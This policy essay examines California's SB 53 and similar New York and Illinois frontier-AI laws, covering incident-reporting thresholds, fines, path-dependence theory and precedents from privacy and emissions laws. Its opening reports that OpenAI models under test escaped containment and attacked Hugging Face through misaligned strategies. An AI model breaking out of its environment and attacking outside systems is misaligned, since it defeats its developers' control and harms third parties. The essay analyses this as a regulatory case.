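In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead hacked the systems surrounding the test, escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The breach was serious, but its immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes it mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. OpenAI says the models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

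SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener said that was a mistake. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. Lowering it might not have been enough, because the definition of a reportable incident contains further hurdles:

- Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.
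- Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if that risk has come about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- Deception by a model counts without any injury, but the model must have used it to get around its developer's controls. It must also have done so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

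OpenAI's models got around controls, so the deception clause comes closest to applying. A company could still argue that a model had not deceived anyone by breaking out of its test environment, or that an attack with limited consequences did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois share California's approach to reportable incidents, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. European law was broader here. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, but warns that future ones may not be.

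A narrow definition has advantages. Reason Foundation worries that reporting could turn into paperwork that buries the important risks, citing the quarterly summaries of internal risk that large developers must file even when nothing has changed. But California's Office of Emergency Services could learn something from those summaries about an internal model like OpenAI's, if the model's training had passed 10^26 operations. The summaries are confidential, so other developers and the public would not learn from them.

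The narrow definition is hardest to reconcile with the evidence argument. Disasters that kill more than 50 people will, with luck, be very rare, so a state that wants to know how frontier models go wrong has to learn mostly from cases in which nobody died. Under the three laws, disclosing most of those cases is voluntary.

### Fines and revenue

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Large developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, or about 17 hours' worth at most. For a company with annual revenue of $2 billion, it is about four hours' worth. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, which the $2 billion company would earn in about 13 hours.

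Suppose the $2 billion company expects a new model to add 5 percent to its revenue, or about $8.3 million a month. It has promised in its framework to run a set of biological tests, which would take another month. If it releases the model without them, the extra month of revenue is about eight times the maximum California fine for one violation, so it gains more than it would be fined even if the Attorney General is certain to find out. If the model had taken $100 million of computing power to train and the violation threatened public safety, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million, which is more than the company would have gained.

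The calculation depends on how courts count violations, which the three laws do not settle. If each skipped test were a separate violation, nine of them would wipe out the gain. A lawsuit from the state would also harm a company beyond the fine, since it could expose internal documents and drive away customers. Fines of this size may be enough to make a company file its paperwork on time, but they are less likely to make it delay a profitable model.

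### The first year of SB 53

By the start of December 2026, California's law had been in force for eleven months, and the state had not yet published its own evidence about it. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly anonymized summaries of the incidents that developers report, and the Attorney General will do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Neither summary has to include how many investigations or fines followed. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the threshold are due by 1 January 2027, the day New York's and Illinois's laws take effect.

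The clearest result so far is political. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 (Tran), but in August 2026 it asked the state to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) connects the request to the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

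Supporters of a modest first law can point out that officials and a leading company both wanted stronger rules within a year. But the evidence that changed their minds came from an attack that SB 53 did not cover, and it became public because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to describe the attack, not through the law's reporting system. The law may have helped by getting companies and officials used to disclosure, but the events can be explained without that.

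Ziosi and her co-writers call SB 53 a critical first step and say more should follow. They want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since their report, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser OpenAI, and another writer the Office of Emergency Services, all of which have a stake in what California does next. Reason Foundation, which wants the law to stay narrow, warned that if the law's reports became routine filings and checklists, that could push legislators towards heavier regulation.

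## Why an early law can be hard to replace

Anthropic wants a lower compute threshold than the one in SB 53, and Wiener, who wrote the bill, has said it was a mistake that the bill didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. People may leave flaws in a law even when its author admits them, because earlier choices make some later choices easier and others harder. Researchers call this path dependence, and lock-in is its extreme form. The theory comes from the study of competing technologies, and even there economists disagree about how often lock-in happens.

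### Choices that reinforce themselves

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island whose residents get their first cars at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Neither side is better, but each becomes more attractive as more people use it. A few chance events, such as a dog running into the road, put one side ahead, and everyone else joins it. After that, paying individual drivers a small amount to change sides would probably have no effect.

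His model replaces the two sides of the road with two technologies, A and B. Two equally common kinds of buyer arrive in random order, and each buyer permanently chooses one technology. One kind prefers A and the other prefers B, but each sale of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers. Suppose the buyers who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 7 before anyone has bought either, and each sale adds 0.5. Once B is seven sales ahead, its lead is worth 3.5 points, which is more than the 3 points by which these buyers preferred A. They then buy B too, and nobody buys A again. If the other buyers prefer B by the same margin and gain as much from each sale, A could just as easily have won.

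Popularity can also make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so some buyers choose other sources of power and the market stays divided.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how an inferior technology can win. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and technology B is worth 4, but each new adopter adds three times as much value to B as to A. With 100 adopters, B would be worth 34 to each of them, compared with 20 for A. The first adopter still chooses A, which makes A the better choice for the second, and eventually everyone adopts A. Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not reverse this outcome, and that people's expectations about later adopters can make it worse.

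### From technologies to laws

Arthur had listed four conditions under which a technology reinforces itself, and Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, thought they were common in politics too. The technology is expensive to set up, so people want to keep using what they have built. They get better at using it with practice. It becomes more useful when others use it. And people who expect it to win choose it, which helps it to win.

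Pierson used an urn to show why timing matters. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball drawn is red, the share of red rises from a half to two-thirds. Once the urn holds 100 balls, no single draw can change the share by as much as one percentage point. Similarly, a serious AI accident in the summer of 2025, while California was rewriting SB 53, might have changed what three states enacted. If the same accident happened after twenty states had copied the law, people seeking changes would have to overcome a settled text in each of them.

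Pierson argued that bad arrangements should last longer in politics than in markets because the usual corrections are weaker. A rival can bankrupt a badly run company, but nothing comparable happens to a badly designed law. Politicians also care most about the next election. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to tackle Social Security's long-term deficit because he did not want to spend political capital on what would be "some other guy's problem" in 2010. A governor who replaced a frontier AI law would likewise have to fight the industry now, while the benefit, a disaster prevented, might come under a later governor.

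Governments, unlike the island's drivers, can make everyone switch at once. Pierson mentions Britain's move to the metric system, but he thinks such changes are rare when switching is expensive.

Courts are a further source of path dependence. Hathaway, in *Path Dependence in the Law*, points to *stare decisis*, under which courts follow the earlier decisions of higher courts and give weight to their own, so each decision makes similar ones more likely. Legislatures have no such duty, and California could repeal SB 53 by an ordinary vote. Hathaway's argument will therefore apply to the frontier AI laws mainly once judges begin to interpret them. If a California court decides what "material" risk means, New York and Illinois courts could look to that decision when they interpret the same word, but they would not have to follow it. Hathaway suggests that courts consider relaxing precedent where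 path dependence is especially harmful, and rapidly changing technology seems to be such a case.

### How rare is true lock-in?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think writers have been too quick to see lock-in. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three claims, or degrees of path dependence, that other writers often treat as one. The frontier AI examples in this table illustrate their categories.

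| Degree | What happens | Frontier AI illustration |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, and nobody is worse off for it | Every state uses California's name for a safety framework |
| Second | An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | A threshold becomes outdated because of progress that nobody foresaw |
| Third | An early choice turns out badly, and people knew of a better one they could have made | A threshold becomes outdated after experts warned that it would, although a workable way to update it was available |

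Liebowitz and Margolis regard only the third degree of path dependence as a failure. The other two arise routinely because choices last and people cannot see the future.

The compute threshold falls between second- and third-degree path dependence. Three months before Newsom signed SB 53, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group he had convened, noted that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling. It advised lawmakers to make sure they could adapt thresholds over time and, if necessary, replace the measure itself. SB 1047's board would have been one way to do this, so SB 53's drafters had a warning and a known remedy. However, Liebowitz and Margolis count an alternative only if it was feasible once all its costs are included, and a bill with such a board might have met another veto. Also,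 few people expected efficiency to improve as fast as it did.

*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) argues that markets can escape a bad path. In Arthur's example, a company that owned technology B could cut its price for early adopters and recover the money later. Buyers who expected a hundred others to join them would see that B was the better choice from the start.

Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the famous cases of lock-in. Many writers say that typists are stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although August Dvorak's layout is better, but Dvorak supervised the US Navy study behind this claim. Sony's Betamax video format had a two-year head start over VHS and still lost among home users, who wanted longer recordings.

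Kobayashi and Ribstein studied state laws on limited liability companies and found that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. This is a reason to doubt that California's wording must prevail. But lawyers use company law every day and can see which provisions cause trouble, whereas some parts of a frontier AI law may go untested for years.

Liebowitz and Margolis are less confident about law than about markets, because no one can profit from selling a better statute. Pierson makes this his main reply to them. The ways they describe for markets to escape lock-in depend on patents, investors and owners who profit from long-term improvements, and no one owns a legal institution in that way. Trial lawyers would gain from a liability law, but they would share the gain with every other lawyer in the state, so each has less reason to pay for the campaign.

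### Five ways copying could preserve a flaw

Developers have written safety frameworks and set up reporting channels to comply with California's law. Pierson warns against calling such investments sunk costs, which economists treat as past spending that should not affect a decision, because the investments continue to provide benefits. Suppose a company's reporting system costs $2 million a year to run, and a better legal design would cut this to $1.5 million but require a new system costing $3 million. Over five years, the company would pay $10 million to keep its system and $10.5 million to switch, so it has a reason to oppose the change, though switching would be cheaper over seven years.

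Compliance costs would probably do little to block liability or licensing, because a developer could still use its framework and test results as evidence of reasonable care in a lawsuit or as part of a license application. These costs may make the law's details harder to change. Ziosi and her colleagues expect California's early decisions about how to apply the law to shape its approach for years. If compliance costs are keeping the law in place, companies that have followed it for years would probably oppose a redesign more strongly than newly covered companies, and would object more to the cost of converting their systems than to the new rule itself.

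**The value of uniform state rules.** Bommasani and colleagues wanted states to try new policies while working towards harmonization, which they thought critical to reducing the burden on developers. The value of uniformity depends on the provision. Different incident forms make a company repeat the same work. A liability rule in one state does not stop a company from following another state's reporting rules. But a permit requirement in one state could delay a release across the country or lead the developer not to release in that state, so the pressure for uniformity should be strongest against state licensing requirements.

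The clearest evidence of lock-in would be an amendment that legislators considered an improvement but rejected because other states did not have it. Illinois legislators wanted to match the other two states, but that did not stop them from adding audits.

**Companies may defend a rule they already meet.** *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) includes the economist George Stigler's critique that regulation often serves the companies it regulates. A large developer that complies with a modest law can cite it as proof that the state has dealt with the problem. Pierson adds that groups with political power can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so small differences in influence grow.

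Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened instead of defending it as it stands. But lowering the threshold, as Anthropic recommends, would keep the law's transparency-only design. Testimony on a liability or licensing bill would be a better test of whether developers will defend the law, because companies that once opposed SB 53 might cite it as a reason to reject anything more.

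**Spent legislative attention.** A legislature that has just passed a frontier AI law may not want to take up another. The order in which bills arrive can then decide which design a state gets. Imagine a legislature with three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | Transparency | Liability | No law |
| Supporters of strong rules | Liability | Transparency | No law |
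| Opponents of regulation | No law | Transparency | Liability |

If moderate legislators prefer a transparency law to a liability law, but prefer either to no law, they will help supporters of strong rules pass a liability bill when the state has no law, but the same bill will fail if the state already has a transparency law. Hathaway's account of path dependence includes cases like this, in which the order of decisions about competing options changes the result. Copying can put transparency first because it supplies a finished bill, which can reach the floor before anyone has drafted an alternative.

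Researchers could look for this effect in New York, where legislators passed a ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, before the state had any frontier AI law. If many of those who voted for the ban opposed a similar bill now and gave the existing act as their reason, the first law would be making a new one harder to pass. In California, Newsom's September 2026 order for new safety rules suggests that a serious incident can renew attention to the issue.

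**Shared definitions.** Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for changing a legal approach depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it. A definition of "frontier model" that appears in one statute is easy to amend. If procurement rules, insurance contracts and child-safety laws all refer to it, legislators must trace the consequences of a change through each of them. Counting such references would show how widely the definition is relied on.

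Definitions can also be copied into a law with a different design. The Future of Life Institute's model liability bill offers the same 10^26 figure as an option, so a state could adopt liability and still keep the outdated threshold. Shared definitions are therefore more likely to preserve that flaw than to stop a state from changing the design.

### A toy model of copying

A toy model with invented numbers shows how the value of uniformity could keep a weaker design in place. A design's value to a state is its merit plus 1 for each state already using it. Transparency has a merit of 5, licensing has a merit of 8, and no state uses licensing. Once four states use transparency, it is worth 9 to the next state, while licensing is worth 8.

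| States already using transparency | Value of transparency | Value of licensing | Next state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | Licensing |
| 1 | 6 | 8 | Licensing |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | Licensing |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | Either |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | Transparency |

When four states have transparency laws, a fifth gets a value of 9 by joining them and 8 by choosing licensing, so it picks transparency, the weaker design. Each of the five then has four partners and a value of 9, and a state that switched to licensing alone would get 8. If all five switched together, each would get 12, but without coordination they are stuck. This would be lock-in in the strong sense, and the remedy would be a common start date, like the one the states used to revise the rules on secured loans, or a federal law.

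The upper rows do not fit what happened. Under the model, the first three states should have chosen licensing, but they did not. California's choice must be explained by something outside the model, such as the veto of SB 1047 or industry opposition. Uniformity alone would have moved New York only if matching California were worth more than 3 points, and Illinois only if matching each of the two earlier states were worth more than 1.5 points. Uniformity therefore better explains what a fifth or tenth state might do than what the first three did.

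States can also improve the design they share. Suppose adding an audit clause is worth 1 point but reduces the benefit of uniformity by 0.4. For a state facing four transparency laws, transparency with the clause would then total 9 + 1 − 0.4 = 9.6, compared with 9 for plain transparency and 8 for licensing. If an accident added 3 points to the merit of licensing, its total would rise to 11, higher than either version of transparency.

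If a smaller accident added 1.5 points, licensing would be worth 9.5, more than plain transparency but less than transparency with audits. Improving the shared law can thus make it less likely to be replaced. People who see a modest law as a stepping stone and people who fear it will become entrenched could both be right about the same audit clause.

All of this depends on the merit scores, which represent what legislators believe about each option and may be wrong. If legislators rate transparency at 8 and licensing at 5, the first state chooses transparency with no law to copy, and every other state would make the same choice without copying. The state laws would look the same as if copying had caused the agreement. New York's vote for a release ban suggests that its legislators valued stricter rules more highly than the final act reflects, but Governor Hochul may have scored the options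 differently. Illinois legislators held no comparable vote before they took up the shared text.

The model also assumes a state must choose one design or the other. In practice, a legislature can keep a transparency law and add a permit requirement. If the addition brought 3 points of merit and reduced uniformity by less than 3 points, the state would add it, and the trap would disappear. Companies that do not want permits would still oppose the requirement. The model leaves out this opposition, which existed before any state had a law to copy.

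### Changing a law without replacing it

The drivers in Arthur's example must choose one side of the road, but laws can change a piece at a time. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) distinguishes replacing rules outright from three slower processes, which political scientists call layering, drift and conversion.

In layering, legislators add new rules on top of old ones, as Illinois did with audits. This is the easiest route to a stronger law because defenders of the old rules keep what they have. A state could add a right to compensation the same way, but that would meet far more resistance.

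Drift happens when the text of a law stays the same but circumstances change its effect. The compute threshold is drifting towards covering fewer capable models. The revenue test is likely to cover more developers over time, because it stays at $500 million while AI companies grow. Drift requires no vote, so anyone who likes its direction only has to block amendments. A frontier AI law could remain law everywhere and still lose much of its effect.

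Conversion means using existing rules for a new purpose. Someone harmed by a model could bring an ordinary negligence suit and use the developer's published framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argued that greater openness would better protect developers with sound, independently verified practices against lawsuits, and leave those with suspect practices the most vulnerable. A transparency law could therefore strengthen liability without any new statute. Companies might respond by promising less in their frameworks, so the effect could weaken with time.

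### The comparison with internet security

Bommasani and colleagues use the history of the internet to support their view that early choices persist. Its designers wrote the first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers saw the dangers early, and a 1976 article listed 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and reached 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. Morris was convicted, but the weaknesses remained. By the time the internet became commercial, Bommasani and colleagues write, its security flaws had "effectively become locked in".

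This is good evidence that early technical choices can last, but weaker evidence about statutes. An internet protocol works only if the machines at both ends use it, so changing it requires millions of owners to switch together. Illinois can amend its frontier AI law without New York's agreement. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) quotes a 1980 passage in which the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that choices about a technology become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. A disclosure law creates some habits and a little investment but hardly any equipment, so Winner's point applies less strongly to it.

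The story also doesn't establish that a better option was available. According to the 1976 article, the complexity of existing operating systems made security very difficult to achieve, and cheaper hardware was one remedy. If the necessary computing power cost too much at the time, the designers' choice belongs in Liebowitz and Margolis's second degree, a regrettable choice that nobody could feasibly have improved on. Engineers have since repaired part of the damage by adding layers, such as encryption, on top of the original protocols.

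The estimate of the damage is also shaky. Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of the missed opportunity at millions of dollars a year, then in the next sentence put consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of national income, which for the United States would be hundreds of billions. They acknowledge that frontier AI differs from the internet because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over their release.

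Bommasani and colleagues use the history to argue for acting soon, because the opportunity may not last. But if early choices do persist, a weak early law is a risk, and so is a late one. Their advice to build safety into the first design fits a law with minimum standards better than it fits SB 53, which left those standards to developers.

### The opposite worry: strict rules that spread

Many critics of state AI laws accept that flawed rules spread and think the strict ones are the problem. R Street, a free-market think tank, and the American Consumer Institute describe this spread as a contagion in R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*. Their main example is Colorado, which in May 2024 passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems in important decisions. Governor Jared Polis warned of a complex compliance regime when he signed it. Legislators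 spent the next two years delaying the law and trying to scale it back, while lawmakers in other states, including Texas and South Carolina, promoted bills on the same model.

A state that copies a law in its first year can pick up a mistake that the original state is already trying to fix. In 2025, for example, California's legislature required large online platforms to label content made by AI. Newsom asked for a fix before the requirement took effect, citing threats to privacy, but according to R Street, the idea had already spread to New York, Florida and Virginia. The risk is the same whether the mistake makes a law too strict or too weak.

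R Street also objects to New York's decision to follow California on frontier models, arguing that judging catastrophic risks requires security clearances and information that federal officials have and state officials lack. It doesn't argue that the shared text is especially burdensome. It makes a stronger case about chatbot laws, which assume that AI means a program that exchanges text with a person. Notices written for chatbots could interrupt tools that help people with hearing or cognitive difficulties in real time. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* warns more generally that prescriptive mandates risk "freezing early assumptions into law".

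The toy model applies equally to this worry. If licensing had the lower merit and four states had already adopted it, the fifth would still choose it for uniformity. Which danger is greater depends on which design is worse and which one states are copying.

For now, states do not seem to be settling on any one strict design. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) reports that most of the thousand or more state AI bills of 2025 were harmless, but that by January 2026 there were many substantive ones, with several rival frameworks on each subject from liability to pricing. More copying between states would reduce this patchwork, but it would also spread any bad rule further.

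Colorado's experience also suggests that strict laws are easier to undo than weak ones. A strict law imposes visible costs on companies, which have the money and motive to seek changes. The people a stronger frontier AI law would protect mostly don't know they are at risk, and Pierson's account of collective action suggests they will struggle to organize. One state is limited evidence, and the law's opponents needed two years of effort. Still, it gives some reason to expect legislators to address excessive duties sooner than missing ones, unless an accident makes the gap obvious.

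## Privacy, data breach and car emission laws that states copied

States copied one another's technology laws long before frontier AI, and some of the copies are old enough to tell whether their flaws lasted. It is fairer to start with early laws that other states used as a model, whatever happened afterwards, because looking only at laws famous for getting stuck would make lock-in seem common. Laws on data breaches, consumer privacy, car emissions and algorithmic discrimination all fit, although most copies of the discrimination law failed to pass.

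### Data breach notices

California passed the first state data breach law in 2002. A company had to tell Californians when an unauthorized person acquired unencrypted computer records that paired their names with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number and its access code. Like SB 53, the law required disclosure but set no standard for safety, which here meant data security. It did let customers sue if a company's failure to notify them caused an injury.

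Almost no other state followed until 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, revealed that it had sold files to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. After officials elsewhere protested, it notified about 110,000 more people. Legislators in other states could see that their own residents had no legal right to be notified. By June 2008, 43 states had breach laws, according to a Computerworld article reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange (2008). South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass one, in 2018.

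Later state breach laws covered more kinds of data, such as medical records, fingerprints and passwords, and many set deadlines for notifying people. New York's 2005 law made companies notify the state's attorney general as well as the people affected. California, whose law came first, borrowed this idea in 2011 for breaches affecting more than 500 residents. Many states, unlike California, excused companies from sending notices when a breach was unlikely to hurt anyone.

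States later added security duties too. California required reasonable security for personal information in 2004, two years after its notification law. Massachusetts brought in detailed security rules in 2010, and New York passed security requirements in 2019. The right to damages took longer to arrive. California's 2018 privacy act let people recover $100 to $750 each, without proving a financial loss, if poor security led to the theft of their data, but few states have gone that far.

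It has been much harder to establish whether the notices work. Sasha Romanosky told Computerworld in 2008 that there seemed to be no evidence that the laws reduced identity theft, based on an early draft by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) that used state-by-state complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. The published version, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), used data for 2002 to 2009, which covered more years and more states with laws. It found that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average.

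Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* estimates the effects of individual provisions instead of treating every breach law as the same policy. It uses complaints going back to 2000 and a method called synthetic control, which compares each state after it adopts a provision with a weighted blend of states without it whose earlier figures closely matched that state's. According to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10 percent, basic disclosure duties and private rights to sue had small effects, and laws that failed to exempt low-risk breaches raised reports by 4 percent.

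California's original text therefore lacked the provision with the largest measured benefit, and copying did not stop states from adding it. By Kesari's measure, an exemption for low-risk breaches improved the law, although it looks like a concession to business. These findings rest on complaints rather than actual thefts. A person who receives a breach notice may check a bank statement, find a fraud and report it, which would make a useful law look harmful.

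*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a later study of breach laws, still calls their effectiveness "far from settled". Researchers had yearly complaint data and states that passed breach laws at different times, but they will have neither for catastrophic AI accidents. They could also compare the provisions of breach laws only because states had not copied California's word for word.

### A privacy law copied from a failed bill

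California also passed the first broad consumer privacy law, in 2018, but most other states took their text from a Washington State bill that never became law. State senator Reuven Carlyle introduced that bill, the Washington Privacy Act, in 2019. It gave people rights to see, correct and delete their personal data and to opt out of some uses of it. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. According to GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*, the Senate passed the bill 46 to 1, but it died in the House. The next year both chambers passed versions, but negotiations collapsed because the House wanted to let consumers sue.

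In March 2021, Virginia enacted a privacy law similar to Washington's proposal. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that the bill came from the Washington proposal and that Microsoft and Amazon had testified for it. An Amazon lobbyist gave the bill's text to its sponsor, according to *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), a scorecard from the advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund. Companies often draft bills for legislators, but here they also supplied the example that lobbyists in other states would cite.

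By December 2024, 19 states had comprehensive privacy laws. The number rose from 20 to 24 in the first half of 2026 (Salow, 2026, *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States*), when Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont joined (CodaMail, 2026, *US State Privacy Laws*). Counts differ partly because some leave out Florida's law, which covers only very large companies.

Supporters and critics of the model agree that states copied it. TechNet, a trade group, told a Minnesota legislator in January 2024 that 12 states had borrowed from the "Virginia/Connecticut framework". Connecticut's 2022 law is a slightly stronger version of Virginia's. The two advocacy groups say that the vast majority of the 19 laws follow the model closely. In *The State of Privacy*, a comparison from a think tank that favours a national law, Johnson (2026) also found that the vast majority share common provisions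 but differ meaningfully in definitions, rights and enforcement.

The scorecard gave nine of the 19 laws an F. Its scores can also show whether later laws were weaker. Grouping them by the year each state first enacted its law gives these figures:

| Year enacted | States | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 (California) | 69 | 69 |
| 2021 | 2 | 27 | 11 to 42 |
| 2022 | 2 | 14 | 6 to 22 |
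| 2023 | 7 | 17 | 4 to 31 |
| 2024 | 7 | 27 | 14 to 52 |

Virginia scored 11. Of the 17 states that acted after it, 13 scored higher, one tied and three scored lower. Later states could therefore go beyond Virginia's law, but none caught up with California. The scores include amendments passed before January 2025, so they don't show exactly what each state first enacted. They also reflect what the two groups want from a privacy law, including strict limits on data collection and a right to sue, so a business group would score the same laws differently.

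### Uniformity as an argument against stronger bills

Lobbyists cited other states' privacy laws as a reason to reject stronger ones. In Oregon, an industry coalition whose members included Amazon and Meta objected that a draft deviated from those laws. In Delaware, a group representing Google and Apple asked legislators to match Virginia and Connecticut more closely. TechNet warned Minnesota in a letter that every new concept or changed definition could confuse consumers and raise compliance costs. Whitney Westerfield, a Kentucky senator who had spent years on a stronger bill, recalled that everyone told him to follow Virginia. "No one could explain why Virginia was the model," he said. Kentucky's Senate passed his bill in 2023, but the state ended up with a law like Virginia's.

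Vermont comes closest to showing lock-in. In 2024 its legislature passed a privacy bill that let consumers sue some companies. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, writing that the right to sue would make Vermont a "national outlier", and urged legislators to adopt Connecticut's law for regional consistency. He therefore rejected what legislators considered an improvement partly because other states didn't have it. But Scott also worried about the cost of lawsuits to small businesses and non-profits, so he might have vetoed the bill even if Connecticut had had no law to recommend.

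Companies were already winning the fight against private lawsuits before states began copying privacy laws, though copying gave them another argument. Washington State's House and Senate disagreed over such lawsuits in 2019 and 2020, before Virginia passed its privacy law, and California's 2018 law allowed them only over certain data breaches. On 11 June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *California No Longer Standard-Setter on Privacy* reported that no state had given consumers a general right to sue under a comprehensive privacy law, though a Massachusetts bill would.

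Washington's House insisted on allowing private lawsuits, and the state still had no comprehensive privacy law seven years after Carlyle introduced his bill. Carlyle calls this letting the perfect be the enemy of the good. Shelley Kloba, who has introduced a stronger bill every year since 2021, told GeekWire that she would consider allowing lawsuits for some violations and leaving others to the attorney general. She said one reason was that other states had later improved their laws.

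### How the privacy laws changed afterwards

Maryland broke with the Virginia model in 2024. Its law limits companies to collecting the personal data they reasonably need for the product or service a customer asks for, and bans the sale of sensitive data. Under the Virginia model, a company can collect much more if its privacy policy mentions it. Sara Love, the Maryland law's sponsor, testified that the industry coalition had sent back her bill rewritten to match the law in Virginia, Delaware or a similar state. The legislature kept the stricter rule, but the law does not let consumers sue.

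States that had adopted the weaker model also later revised it. Eight states amended their privacy laws in 2025, according to JD Supra's *On the Ninth Day of Data… State of the States* (2025). Virginia itself has since banned the sale of precise location data, as have Maryland, Connecticut and Oregon. Connecticut and Maryland forbid companies to use personal data to set prices for individual customers. *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* (Duball and White, 2026) describes how Connecticut also borrowed from California's system for deleting records held by data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Connecticut's brokers must register from 2027, and by July 2028 residents should be able to ask all of them to delete their data with a single request. James Maroney, who wrote Connecticut's original privacy law, also wrote these amendments.

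A minor clause in the first text, Carlyle's bill, proved useful. It let people opt out of automated profiling that had legal or similarly important effects on them. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told GeekWire that states with rules on automated decisions had built them on their privacy laws. Other parts have aged badly. A right to delete personal data is hard to apply to a trained language model, which does not store a person's records in a table. Carlyle now thinks a limit on data collection, like Maryland's, makes some sense.

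These changes support the view that a modest first law is a stepping stone to stronger rules. They have mostly added duties for companies and rules for particular data, but have not changed who can sue.

California voters took a different approach and deliberately locked in their privacy law against weakening. In November 2020 they approved Proposition 24, which expanded the 2018 privacy act and created an agency to enforce it. The legislature can amend the measure by an ordinary majority, but only in ways that are consistent with its purpose and further it. Weakening it would take another public vote. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer behind the measure, wanted to stop companies from persuading legislators to weaken the act. The restriction can also make a redesign harder, because opponents can ask a court to decide whether the redesign furthers the original purpose. Even with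 this protection, Maryland and Connecticut had overtaken California on data protection by June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government.

### Car emissions and upward copying

Car emissions are the best-known American example of states copying a strict rule. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but made an exception for California, which already had standards and had severe smog. California must ask the federal government, now through the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for a waiver, and its standards must be at least as protective overall as the federal ones.

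Section 177 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress added in 1977, lets other states adopt California's car emission standards. States that do so must copy the standards exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. Copying can only make a state's rules stricter than the federal ones. A state can choose the federal rules or California's, but it cannot write its own, even as a compromise between the two.

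New York and Massachusetts were the first to use Section 177, in the early 1990s, and about a third of the states eventually adopted at least some of California's standards. Each new adopter gave carmakers more reason to build a single cleaner car for the whole country. Suppose a company sells 4 million cars a year in the United States, a cleaner car costs $300 more to make, and maintaining a second, dirtier design costs $800 million a year. If only California, with 10 percent of sales, has the strict rule, the dirtier design saves $300 on 3.6 million cars, or $1.08 billion, so the company keeps both. If states with 40 percent of sales have the rule, the saving falls to $720 million, less than the cost of the second design, so the company sells only the cleaner car, even in states that never copied California.

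Federal rules also moved towards California's. In 2010 the EPA adopted national greenhouse gas standards for cars after an agreement with California and the carmakers. California kept tightening its own standards. Its Advanced Clean Cars II rule required electric vehicles to make up 35 percent of new car sales in 2026 and 100 percent by 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The states that copied California did not have to negotiate each new version, because California drafted it. They could also leave, as Virginia did at the end of 2024 after choosing California's car standards in 2021.

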